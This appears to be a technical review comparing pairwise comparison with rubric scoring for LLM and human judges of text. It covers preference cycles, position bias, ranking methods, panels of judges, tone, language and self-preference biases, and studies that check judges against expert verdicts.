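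Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of beating B, and B an 80% chance of beating C. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so A's odds against C should be 16 to 1, or 94%. If the judge gives A only a 49% chance of beating C, the hard measure counts a cycle. If it gives A a 55% chance, the hard measure counts no cycle, although 55% is almost as far from 94%. The soft measure is large in both cases.

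The table shows both measures for four sets of three models. A higher number means less consistency.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, hard | GPT-4-Turbo, soft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard | GPT-3.5-Turbo, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| Clear gap, then a small one | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| Small gap, then a clear one | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
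| Small gaps only | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo made about twice as many cycles when all three models were similar as when they were clearly different. Noise would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the judge's preferences were incoherent.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the size of the gaps, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. Position bias is the likely reason, since swapping the order of the answers changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs for more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders leaves such a judge with almost no preference, so tiny differences decide the verdict.

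Some of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences still formed cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference, so position bias can't explain every cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may compare different pairs of similar answers on different grounds, as in rock-paper-scissors. Noise is another possible explanation, since making two calls per order doesn't remove all of it.

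Adding a checklist to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. The two judges tested date from 2023, so newer models may respond differently.

### Why published cycle rates vary so much

Rates in other studies range from below 1% to 68%, largely because the studies count different things. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of long answers to questions, the share of tested triples that formed a cycle was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

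*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on machine-written summaries and similar outputs. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But between 33% and 50% of the source documents had at least one cycle, and for one document, 30% of the triples were cycles. The paper argues that random noise can't explain this concentration. However, noise also produces more cycles when the texts are close in quality, and the paper itself observes that outputs for the worst documents typically differed only subtly.

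*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of answers belonged to at least one cycle when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. A single cycle can involve many answers, so this figure is much higher than the share of triples that form a cycle. The study also treats a verdict as a tie if it flips when the order of the two answers is swapped, and it lets ties form part of a cycle. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers count as inconsistent.

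A judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C needn't be making a mistake. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the judge may notice only the larger difference between A and C. Ties account for most reported violations, including 85% to 90% of those in one study cited by Brocai and Becker. A developer comparing published violation rates should first check whether they are shares of triples, answers or documents, and how each study handled ties.

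### When the choice of baseline changes the ranking

Many automatic leaderboards compare each model only with a fixed baseline model and rank the models by win rate. If a judge's preferences don't fit a single scale, a different baseline can give a different ranking. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 72% of the time. Then B ranks above A if the baseline is C, but below A if the baseline is B.

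This example contains no cycle, because A beats B and C, and B beats C. It breaks only the strong condition. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles, so one ranking agreed with every head-to-head result. But when the researchers ranked the models using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any given pair of these rankings.

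These figures may be less bad than they sound, because a model that moves up one place pushes another down, and both count as changed. The paper's example of inconsistency between models is also mild. GPT-4-Turbo, judging its own answers, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72% of the time, which meets even the strong condition.

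The proposed solution is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the results and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes.

| | Spearman correlation, fixed baseline | Spearman correlation, round robin | Kendall correlation, fixed baseline | Kendall correlation, round robin |
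|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction for length | 81.4% | 85.4% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| With correction for length | 95.0% | 96.4% | 82.1% | 86.3% |

Replacing the fixed baseline with a round robin raised the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The Kendall correlation, which is easier to interpret, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena's human ranking fell from 17 to 13. Correcting for answer length helped far more, reducing the number of disagreements from 35 to 17 with the fixed baseline.

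The round robin also used 190 matches between models, while the fixed baseline used 19. Some of the gain may therefore come from ten times as many judgments rather than from avoiding a bad baseline. A fairer test would give the baseline method the same number of judgments, for instance by using several baselines.

### Two measures of consistency without an answer key

Cycles and order effects can be hard to separate, and one popular pair of measures largely mixes them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge gave 30 verdicts per question, comparing all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed.

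The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the same as order disagreement in the previous section. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy set, the six answers came from models of clearly different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows results for nine of the judges and for 20 graduate-level researchers, who judged a sample of 50 questions.

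| Judge | Order disagreement, easy | Order disagreement, hard | Changes needed, hard | Changes not explained by order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 27% | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 33% | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 40% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16% | 46% | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% | 7.7 | 0.7 |
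| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| People | 15% | 33% | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. If a judge gives different verdicts on a pair in the two orders, at least one of those verdicts has to change before any ranking can fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 25% of the 15 pairs, an average of 3.75 pairs per hard question, so its verdicts needed at least 3.75 changes. They needed 4.08, so contradictions between different pairs account for only about 0.3 of the changes.

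For every judge in the table, the second measure mostly repeats the first. When a developer can settle each disputed pair in whichever way suits the ranking, the remaining verdicts fit together almost perfectly. This shows that order disagreement is the larger problem, but it doesn't prove that the judges have coherent preferences, because settling disputed pairs this way can hide cycles. The human figures are not directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders of each pair.

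Zarei and colleagues found something similar in their study of science summaries. They counted cycles only among triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these triples were cycles in any combination of judge and layout, and four of the eight combinations had none. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples qualified in each combination, and these were presumably the easiest to rank. Even with no cycles in 117 triples, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

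Feng and colleagues also tested whether judges contradict themselves because they apply different criteria to different pairs. They had the judge write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced order disagreement by 16% and the number of changes needed by 11%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

### Turning verdicts into a ranking

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model always produces a ranking, even from coin tosses. Suppose a judge compares three texts ten times per pair, and A beats B six times, B beats C six times, and C beats A six times. Each text has ten wins in total, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The cycle is visible only in the poor fit between that prediction and the observed 60% win rates.

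When a judge compares every pair of texts equally often, ranking the texts by Bradley-Terry strength gives the same order as counting wins. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when texts have been compared with different opponents, because it counts a win over a strong text for more than a win over a weak one.

A developer can fit the ranking model either to the winners or to the judge's probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using eight small open models as judges of summaries. For six of the eight, using only the winners gave a ranking closer to the human one. The probabilities contain more information, but they can make the ranking worse if their sizes are inconsistent.

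Elo, the rating system from chess, updates ratings after every match. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser loses the same number, where E is the winner's expected chance of winning and K is a fixed step size, often 32. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

Elo ratings depend on the order of matches because each update depends on the current ratings. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, A wins the first five matches, and B wins the next five. With K = 32, B finishes about 50 points ahead, which implies B will win 57% of future matches between them. Reversing the order puts A about 50 points ahead. The Bradley-Terry model rates the two equally in both cases.

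Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players because their ability changes. A text doesn't change, so it is better to rank texts by fitting all the verdicts together. Many leaderboards that report "Elo" scores already do this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model and converting the strengths to the Elo scale, as Xu and colleagues did.

### How many calls a ranking needs

A Swiss tournament avoids most of the comparisons a round robin requires by matching texts with similar records in each round. A larger share of its comparisons are also close, and close comparisons are the most informative.

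Xu and colleagues adapted this idea to add new models to a leaderboard. Their method compares the new model with one opponent, estimates the new model's strength, and picks the next opponent near that estimate. Each comparison roughly halves the range of possible positions, so placing a model on a leaderboard of 100 takes 7 matches instead of 99. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full round robin. But each match covered the whole set of instructions, so its result was much less noisy than a single verdict. If texts were ranked using single verdicts, one early mistake could put a text in the wrong half of the ranking.

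The table shows the number of calls for n texts, with one judge and one run per comparison. The Swiss figures assume enough rounds to leave a single unbeaten text.

| Method | Calls in one order | 100 texts, one order | 100 texts, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each text once | n | 100 | – |
| Comparing with a fixed baseline text | n − 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Swiss tournament | n/2 × log₂ n, rounded up | 350 | 700 |
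| Ten comparisons per text | 10n | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Round robin with a panel of three judges | 3n(n − 1)/2 | 14,850 | 29,700 |

Skipping pairs saves more calls as the number of texts grows. One survey in the political-science replication had 1,402 answers, which make 982,101 pairs. The researchers used 28,040 of them, or 20 per answer, which was still 20 times as many calls as scoring each answer once.

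### Panels of judges

A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's peculiarities, but counting all votes equally gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Qian and colleagues address this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. For judge k, the log-odds that text i beats text j are:

(s_i − s_j) / σ_k

A small σ_k means judge k responds strongly to differences between texts. If one text's strength is 1 higher than another's, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with σ_k = 2 prefers it 62%. The software estimates the texts' strengths and each judge's σ_k together, without human labels.

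The panel consisted of the eight small models, and the table shows the average correlation between their rankings of summaries and the human rankings.

| Method | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Panel, average probabilities | 0.452 |
| Panel, Bradley-Terry on winners | 0.473 |
| Panel, Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.494 |
| Panel, weighted by reliability | 0.505 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.504 |

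Weighting improved the panel a little, but eight judges together did no better than the best one alone. The method is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The judges' estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with their actual performance and at 0.90 with how rarely they made cycles.

The second correlation also points to a weakness. A judge that always prefers the longer text never produces a cycle, because texts can be ranked by length. If most of the panel shares that preference, the method will treat length as quality and may give these judges more weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can tell a biased majority from a correct one without outside information.

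Panels had modest effects on consistency too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a panel of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 had an order disagreement of 40.0% on the hard set, compared with 41.5% for its best member. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had 25.0%, so choosing a better judge helped much more than adding weaker ones. Having several copies of a model debate before the verdict often reduced consistency. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised order disagreement on the hard set from 39% to 65%.

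### Why scores never form cycles

Absolute scores can't form a cycle if each text has a single score. If A has 8 points, B has 7 and C has 6, then A is above C. This is a property of numbers, so it would be true even if the judge had picked the scores at random.

Noise can make pairwise verdicts contradict one another within a single run, whereas scoring gives a consistent ranking in every run, though the rankings may differ from run to run. A cycle rate of zero is therefore not evidence that scoring is more reliable. Scoring can produce cycles only if the judge scores the texts again for each comparison, so that A might get 8 points against B but 5 against C.

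Pokharel and colleagues show that pairwise judges, too, can do better on one of these two kinds of consistency than on the other. Three small open models ranked people in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but its rankings were never the most stable between runs. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings on all four and the most cycles on three. When a judge has few cycles but its rankings change between runs, they recommend collecting more comparisons, since each run used only 40% of the pairs.

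Removing cycles does little for accuracy either. Yu and colleagues trained a small judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, and trained another copy after discarding the roughly 20% of verdicts that caused cycles. The share of answers in a cycle fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%.

A developer can compare the consistency of the two formats by running each one several times on the same texts and measuring how closely its rankings agree. For a fair comparison, both formats should get the same number of judge calls, because a round robin of 100 texts takes about as many calls as scoring every text 50 times.

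## Whether length, tone and other irrelevant features sway one format more

A judge that always prefers the longer text would pass every test described so far, because it gives the same verdict on every run and in either order, and its verdicts never form a cycle. To find such preferences, researchers change a feature that should not matter, such as an answer's tone, and check whether the judgment changes. Most studies that tried this in both formats found pairwise comparison easier to sway than rubric scoring. The evidence supports this finding for some features, but the best-known figures overstate the difference.

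### Why a second text can distract the judge

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains the proposed mechanism with a job interview. An interviewer is choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job. Bob has stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and the interviewer may pick her because fluency is the easiest difference to notice. An interviewer who meets only Bob has no such contrast and is more likely to consider whether he can do the job.

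Something similar may happen to an AI judge. If one answer sounds confident and the other hesitant, telling the judge to ignore tone doesn't remove the contrast from the prompt. When the answers are equally good, the judge may have only tone to decide on.

The Bradley-Terry model can include an irrelevant feature much as it includes order. The log-odds that text i beats text j become:

s_i − s_j + c(f_i − f_j)

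Here f_i is the amount of the feature in text i, and c is the weight the judge gives it. Suppose text i is better by 0.4, only text j is assertive, and c is 1. The log-odds that text i wins are 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the better text wins 35% of the time. If both texts are equally assertive, tone cancels out and the better text wins 60% of the time.

In absolute scoring, the effect of a shared feature does not cancel. If both texts are assertive, both scores go up, which leaves the ranking unchanged but may lift a weak text over a pass mark. Comparison therefore protects against features that the two texts share. The dispute is about features that only one text has, and whether c is larger when the judge sees both texts.

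### Flips and ties after a change of tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Four open models from 2024 compared answers in pairs, in both orders and with ties allowed, and also scored each answer from 1 to 7. Another model rewrote some answers to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. For example, one question asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but one answer gives 15, and its assertive version calls this "indisputable".

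The first dataset was MT-Bench, with answers from six models to 80 open-ended questions. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the other one, and checked whether it now won. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers and 9% when they scored them. These rates were almost the same for all three features.

The second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts. Each combines a question with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. The judges had to assess only the formatting. Each pair consisted of an answer and a rewritten version of it, and both followed all three rules, so the correct verdict was a tie.

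| Judge | Flips, comparison (MT-Bench) | Flips, scores (MT-Bench) | Ties, comparison (IFEval-TweakSet) | Ties, scores (IFEval-TweakSet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

In comparison, the two large judges changed their verdicts about as often as the two small ones. With scores, they did slightly better.

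The flip rates don't control for the effect of rewriting itself. A neutral paraphrase by the same model might also have changed some verdicts, for instance by tidying up clumsy sentences. On open-ended questions, where the judge can consider more than formatting, a more courteous or confident answer may really be a little better.

The tie rates are hard to interpret. Ties were correct here, but a judge that gave every answer a 7 would also tie on every pair. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as averages weighted by the judge's probabilities. Two such averages would almost never be identical, so the tie counts presumably come from whole-number scores. The averages might have shown a slight preference for the rewritten answers even where the whole-number scores tied.

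### What a coarse scale can hide

Suppose a judge's impression of answer X is 5.3 and its impression of answer Y is 5.1. X wins a pairwise comparison, but if the judge scores in whole numbers, both answers get a 5. Y is then rewritten in a more assertive tone, which raises the judge's impression of it by 0.3, to 5.4. Y now wins the comparison, but both scores are still 5. The tone affected the judge's impression equally in both formats but changed only the result of the comparison.

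The bias can still affect average scores. If the judge's impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, a rise of 0.3 moves 30% of answers up one point, so the average rises by 0.3. A chatbot that always sounds assertive would gain that much on average over many questions, unless its answers already had the top score.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of recorded speech by making clips 6 decibels louder, which changes neither the words nor the voice. All five judges that could compare clips favored the louder version, at rates of 54% to 62% when a tie counts as half, but one of them, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical scores. Human listeners favored the louder clip at a rate of 61%, so checking the judges against people would not have exposed this bias.

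The same study tested wordiness separately from length. The judges preferred a fuller sentence to a concise one with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the listeners. Padding the concise clip with silence or repeating it did not make it win, so the judges were responding to the richer wording. Their scores, unlike their pairwise choices, showed no consistent preference for it.

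A scale can also be so coarse that it hides all differences between replies. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many judges gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs tied, and their agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance. Such scores don't vary with tone or with quality.

### Adding real differences in quality

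Tripathi and colleagues address this problem in a second experiment. For each IFEval-TweakSet prompt, they paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. They then made the rule-breaking answers more assertive. The judges were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Before the rewriting, both formats usually ranked the better answer higher. Afterwards, comparison was much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring remained about as accurate.

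A coarse scale can't produce this result. Ties counted as errors, so a judge that tied every pair would have had an accuracy of zero. Rounding also can't reverse an order. If X gets a 5 and Y gets a 4, the judge's unrounded impression of X was higher too, and a comparison using the same impressions would favor X. Since comparison often favored the assertive answer that broke the rules where scoring did not, the judges must have given tone more weight, relative to the rules, when they saw both answers. The job-interview mechanism predicts this effect, and this experiment is much better evidence for it than the tie rates are.

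But the evidence covers only one feature, two judges and formatting rules that a judge can check by reading a single text. Neither judge reasoned before answering, although current models usually do.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether an assertive tone can raise a model's rank, by rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked of the six MT-Bench models. Under comparison, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, these models climbed sharply, while the ranking from scores changed less. But the ranking from scores was badly wrong before the rewriting, since it placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three.

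### When the worse answer looks better

*The Comparative Trap* tested both formats on two sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. One was an ordinary set of 1,131 verdicts from MT-Bench. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but fails to follow the instruction. In one pair, the task is to find the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer gives the wrong derivative, 2x + 5, in a friendly full sentence, and the other gives only the correct one, 4x + 5.

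The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones. The columns headed "separate first" refer to the remedy described below.

| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: separate first | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: separate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
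| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

All four judges did better with scoring on the adversarial pairs and with pairwise comparison on the ordinary ones. A fifth judge, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, did better with scoring on both. GPT-3.5's accuracy with pairwise comparison was 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers misled it.

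On the adversarial pairs, the advantage of scoring shrinks as the judges improve, from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points, or about six pairs, for GPT-4o. These judges are all old, and if the trend continued, current models would do almost as well comparing such answers as scoring them. However, pairs designed to fool a 2023 judge may be too easy for current models to test this.

Ties probably explain much of scoring's poor result on the ordinary set, where the judges gave whole-number scores. Jeong and colleagues instead used probability-weighted average scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, and GPT-4o judged 90% of the pairs correctly by scoring and 94% by comparison. That 4-point gap is far smaller than the 17-point gap on MT-Bench, though the pairs were different.

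The study also examined 100 wrong comparisons in which the judge had first listed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the judge can detect the flaw but that comparing the answers leads it to the wrong choice. That is plausible, but the prompt asked for weaknesses, and a judge that lists several may include the decisive one without identifying how serious it is.

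### Assessing each text before comparing

The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge first write a short assessment of each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the other answer. The judge then sees both answers with both assessments and picks a winner.

Across six judges, PREPAIR raised average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 60% to 71%. The paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative improvement, which gives great weight to judges with low initial accuracy. GPT-3.5 gained 18 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini gained 10, and GPT-4o gained 0.3, which amounts to one pair. On the ordinary set, PREPAIR was about as accurate as plain comparison for two judges and about 3 points less accurate for the other two.

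Most of the gain came from assessing each answer separately. When the judges wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, average accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the verdict made three of the six judges at least 2 points less accurate.

PREPAIR adds relatively few calls when each text appears in many comparisons, because the judge can reuse its assessment of that text. For 100 texts in a round robin, it adds 100 calls to the 4,950 comparisons. This makes it a practical precaution for rankings, especially with a small judge.

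### The language of the answer

Language shows both sides of the formula, because two answers may be in different languages or share one.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges not to consider the language. When the question was in English, most judges favored English answers, choosing correctly more often when the correct answer was the English one. With questions in other languages, the results varied. Aya Expanse still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus almost always favored the language of the question.

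Judges may favor English because they prefer predictable text and know English best. Zhou and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. More predictable answers tended to win, but this explained only part of the language bias, and least of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The study found this bias in pairwise comparison but did not test scoring, so it doesn't show whether scoring is less biased.

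When both texts are in the same language, comparison can be steadier than scoring. In *MuRating* (2025), GPT-4o judged 200 pairs of English texts translated into Arabic and another 200 translated into Spanish. Its comparisons hardly changed with the translation, but its scores varied considerably, particularly between 3 and 6 on the 10-point scale. A translation that makes both texts slightly awkward lowers both scores but doesn't change which text the judge prefers.

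Scores can still rank texts well within one language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that scores shifted greatly between languages, but the share of pairs in the right order changed by only about 5 percentage points. The paper derived that order from the scores themselves and counted ties as correct, which somewhat inflates the accuracy. Still, the result suggests that the main danger is using one pass mark for several languages.

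### A judge's own answers

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) shows why measuring a model's bias toward its own answers requires an outside standard of quality. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers higher scores, but that may be because they were better.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of the two formats, because the judges received the same criteria in both. On IFEval, a program determined which of two answers followed more of the instructions. The researchers measured how often a judge failed to mark down the worse answer, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge made this mistake on 30% of its own losing answers and 20% of those from unrelated models, the ratio would be 1.5. For the nine open models tested in every format, self-preference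 was clearly stronger in pairwise comparison than with scores or yes/no criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge recognizes its own answer more easily when it sees another answer beside it.

Objective criteria did not eliminate the bias. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, judges had to predict whether a program would pass each of several tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the program itself. These errors were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5's own programs also tend to fail in ways that are hard to spot, but among programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was 0 in the easiest group.

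On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was less likely to overlook failures in its own answers than in those of unrelated models.

Judges also differ from one another in pairwise comparison. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed Elo ratings from each judge's comparisons. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little, but the direction of each difference is informative. Adjusting each judge toward the consensus raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Like other ways of pooling judges, this method can't correct a preference that most of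 them share.

Absolute scoring is vulnerable to a different cue, labels that attribute work to the judge itself or to another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten models scored the selections from 1 to 7. Because every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, judges could not identify the author by writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared once the analysis corrected for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

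The researchers then labeled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those labeled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed the effect. A developer can avoid it by leaving authorship out of the prompt, but a judge could still recognize its own style.

### When each format is more robust

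Absolute scoring is more robust than pairwise comparison when the texts differ in tone or wording and the judge can check quality in a single text, such as whether it follows formatting rules or gets a derivative right. The advantage is largest for weak judges and for texts polished to win. It helps only if the scores also vary with quality, which a developer can check by scoring texts with known defects. Probability-weighted average scores are better for this check because ties between whole-number scores can hide small effects. For example, the judge is usable if an assertive tone adds 0.3 points and a broken instruction subtracts 2. If the broken instruction subtracts only 0.2, tone affects the score more than the instruction does, even if most of the whole-number scores tie.

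Pairwise comparison is more robust than rubric scoring to anything that affects both texts equally, such as a shared language or a judge that has become more lenient. Developers can sometimes make the texts alike themselves, as Zarei and colleagues did when they matched summaries for length. Irrelevant features are less likely to distract the judge when it compares ordinary answers that nobody designed to fool it, and comparison picks up differences between such answers that scores miss.

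Scoring isn't more resistant than comparison to every kind of manipulation. Nagl cites a study in which certain inserted phrases swayed scores more than comparisons. When a judge would be evaluating its own answers, using a judge from another model family reduces bias more than changing the format does. If that isn't possible, scoring each answer separately is safer than comparing answers directly.

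## Which format tracks quality better when both are tested on the same work

A judge can ignore tone and length and still fail to tell good work from bad. Four studies have compared how well the two formats track quality by using both on the same texts and checking the results against an outside standard. The texts were legal work, conference papers, law exams and student essays. Pairwise comparison did much better on the legal work and the essays. The format made no difference on the law exams, and the better format for the conference papers depended on where the researchers set the pass mark.

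### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues needed texts that they could rank before anyone judged them, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 tasks at three levels of quality. The tasks, which lawyers had written for testing legal AI, included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor and drafting questions for a first client interview. The model's instructions listed six qualities, including completeness, precision and nuance, and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so the results don't depend on one unusually good or bad text.

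Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged the texts. For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched formats from one task to the next and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise verdicts.

| | Comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
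| Higher-level text came out ahead, single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Levels in the right order after pooling the lawyers | 82 of 90 pairs | 51 of 90 pairs |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Chance would give 50%, 45 of 90 pairs and a correlation of 0, so the rubric scores were only slightly better than guessing.

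The time saved by comparing depends on the number of texts. Three texts make three pairs, so both formats needed three judgments per task. Ten texts make 45 pairs, and at these speeds a lawyer would need 86 minutes to compare them all but 47 minutes to score them.

### How 67% per verdict becomes a correlation of 0.908

Individual lawyers comparing two texts picked the one from the higher level only 66.9% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 comes from pooling about 17 lawyers' verdicts on each pair of levels. If each verdict had a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The majority was actually right on 82 of 90 pairs, or 91%.

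With three levels, the rank correlation for a task is 1 if the order is right and 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped. If four tasks in five have the right order and the rest have one such swap, the average is 0.9.

The lawyers' verdicts fit the assumption of independence well. Two independent verdicts that are each right 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), and in the study, two verdicts on the same task and pair of levels agreed 55.3% of the time. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the texts, which helps explain why their errors were so unrelated.

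Pooling helps much less when each judgment is right only 54.2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a majority of 17 such judgments would be right only about 64% of the time. A difference of 13 percentage points between single judgments therefore becomes a much larger difference between pooled rankings. The correlations are the relevant figures for someone who plans to pool many verdicts, and the accuracy rates of 67% and 54% are the relevant ones for someone who will act on a single verdict.

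Yang and colleagues also point out that collecting more rubric scores may not help at all. With more scores, the ranking by average score settles into the order the rubric implies, which can be wrong if the rubric measures the wrong things.

### What the AI judges did

All eight AI judges tested on the same material did better when comparing texts than when scoring them against a rubric. The table shows, for five of the judges, how often each rated the higher-level text above the lower-level one.

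| Judge | Comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

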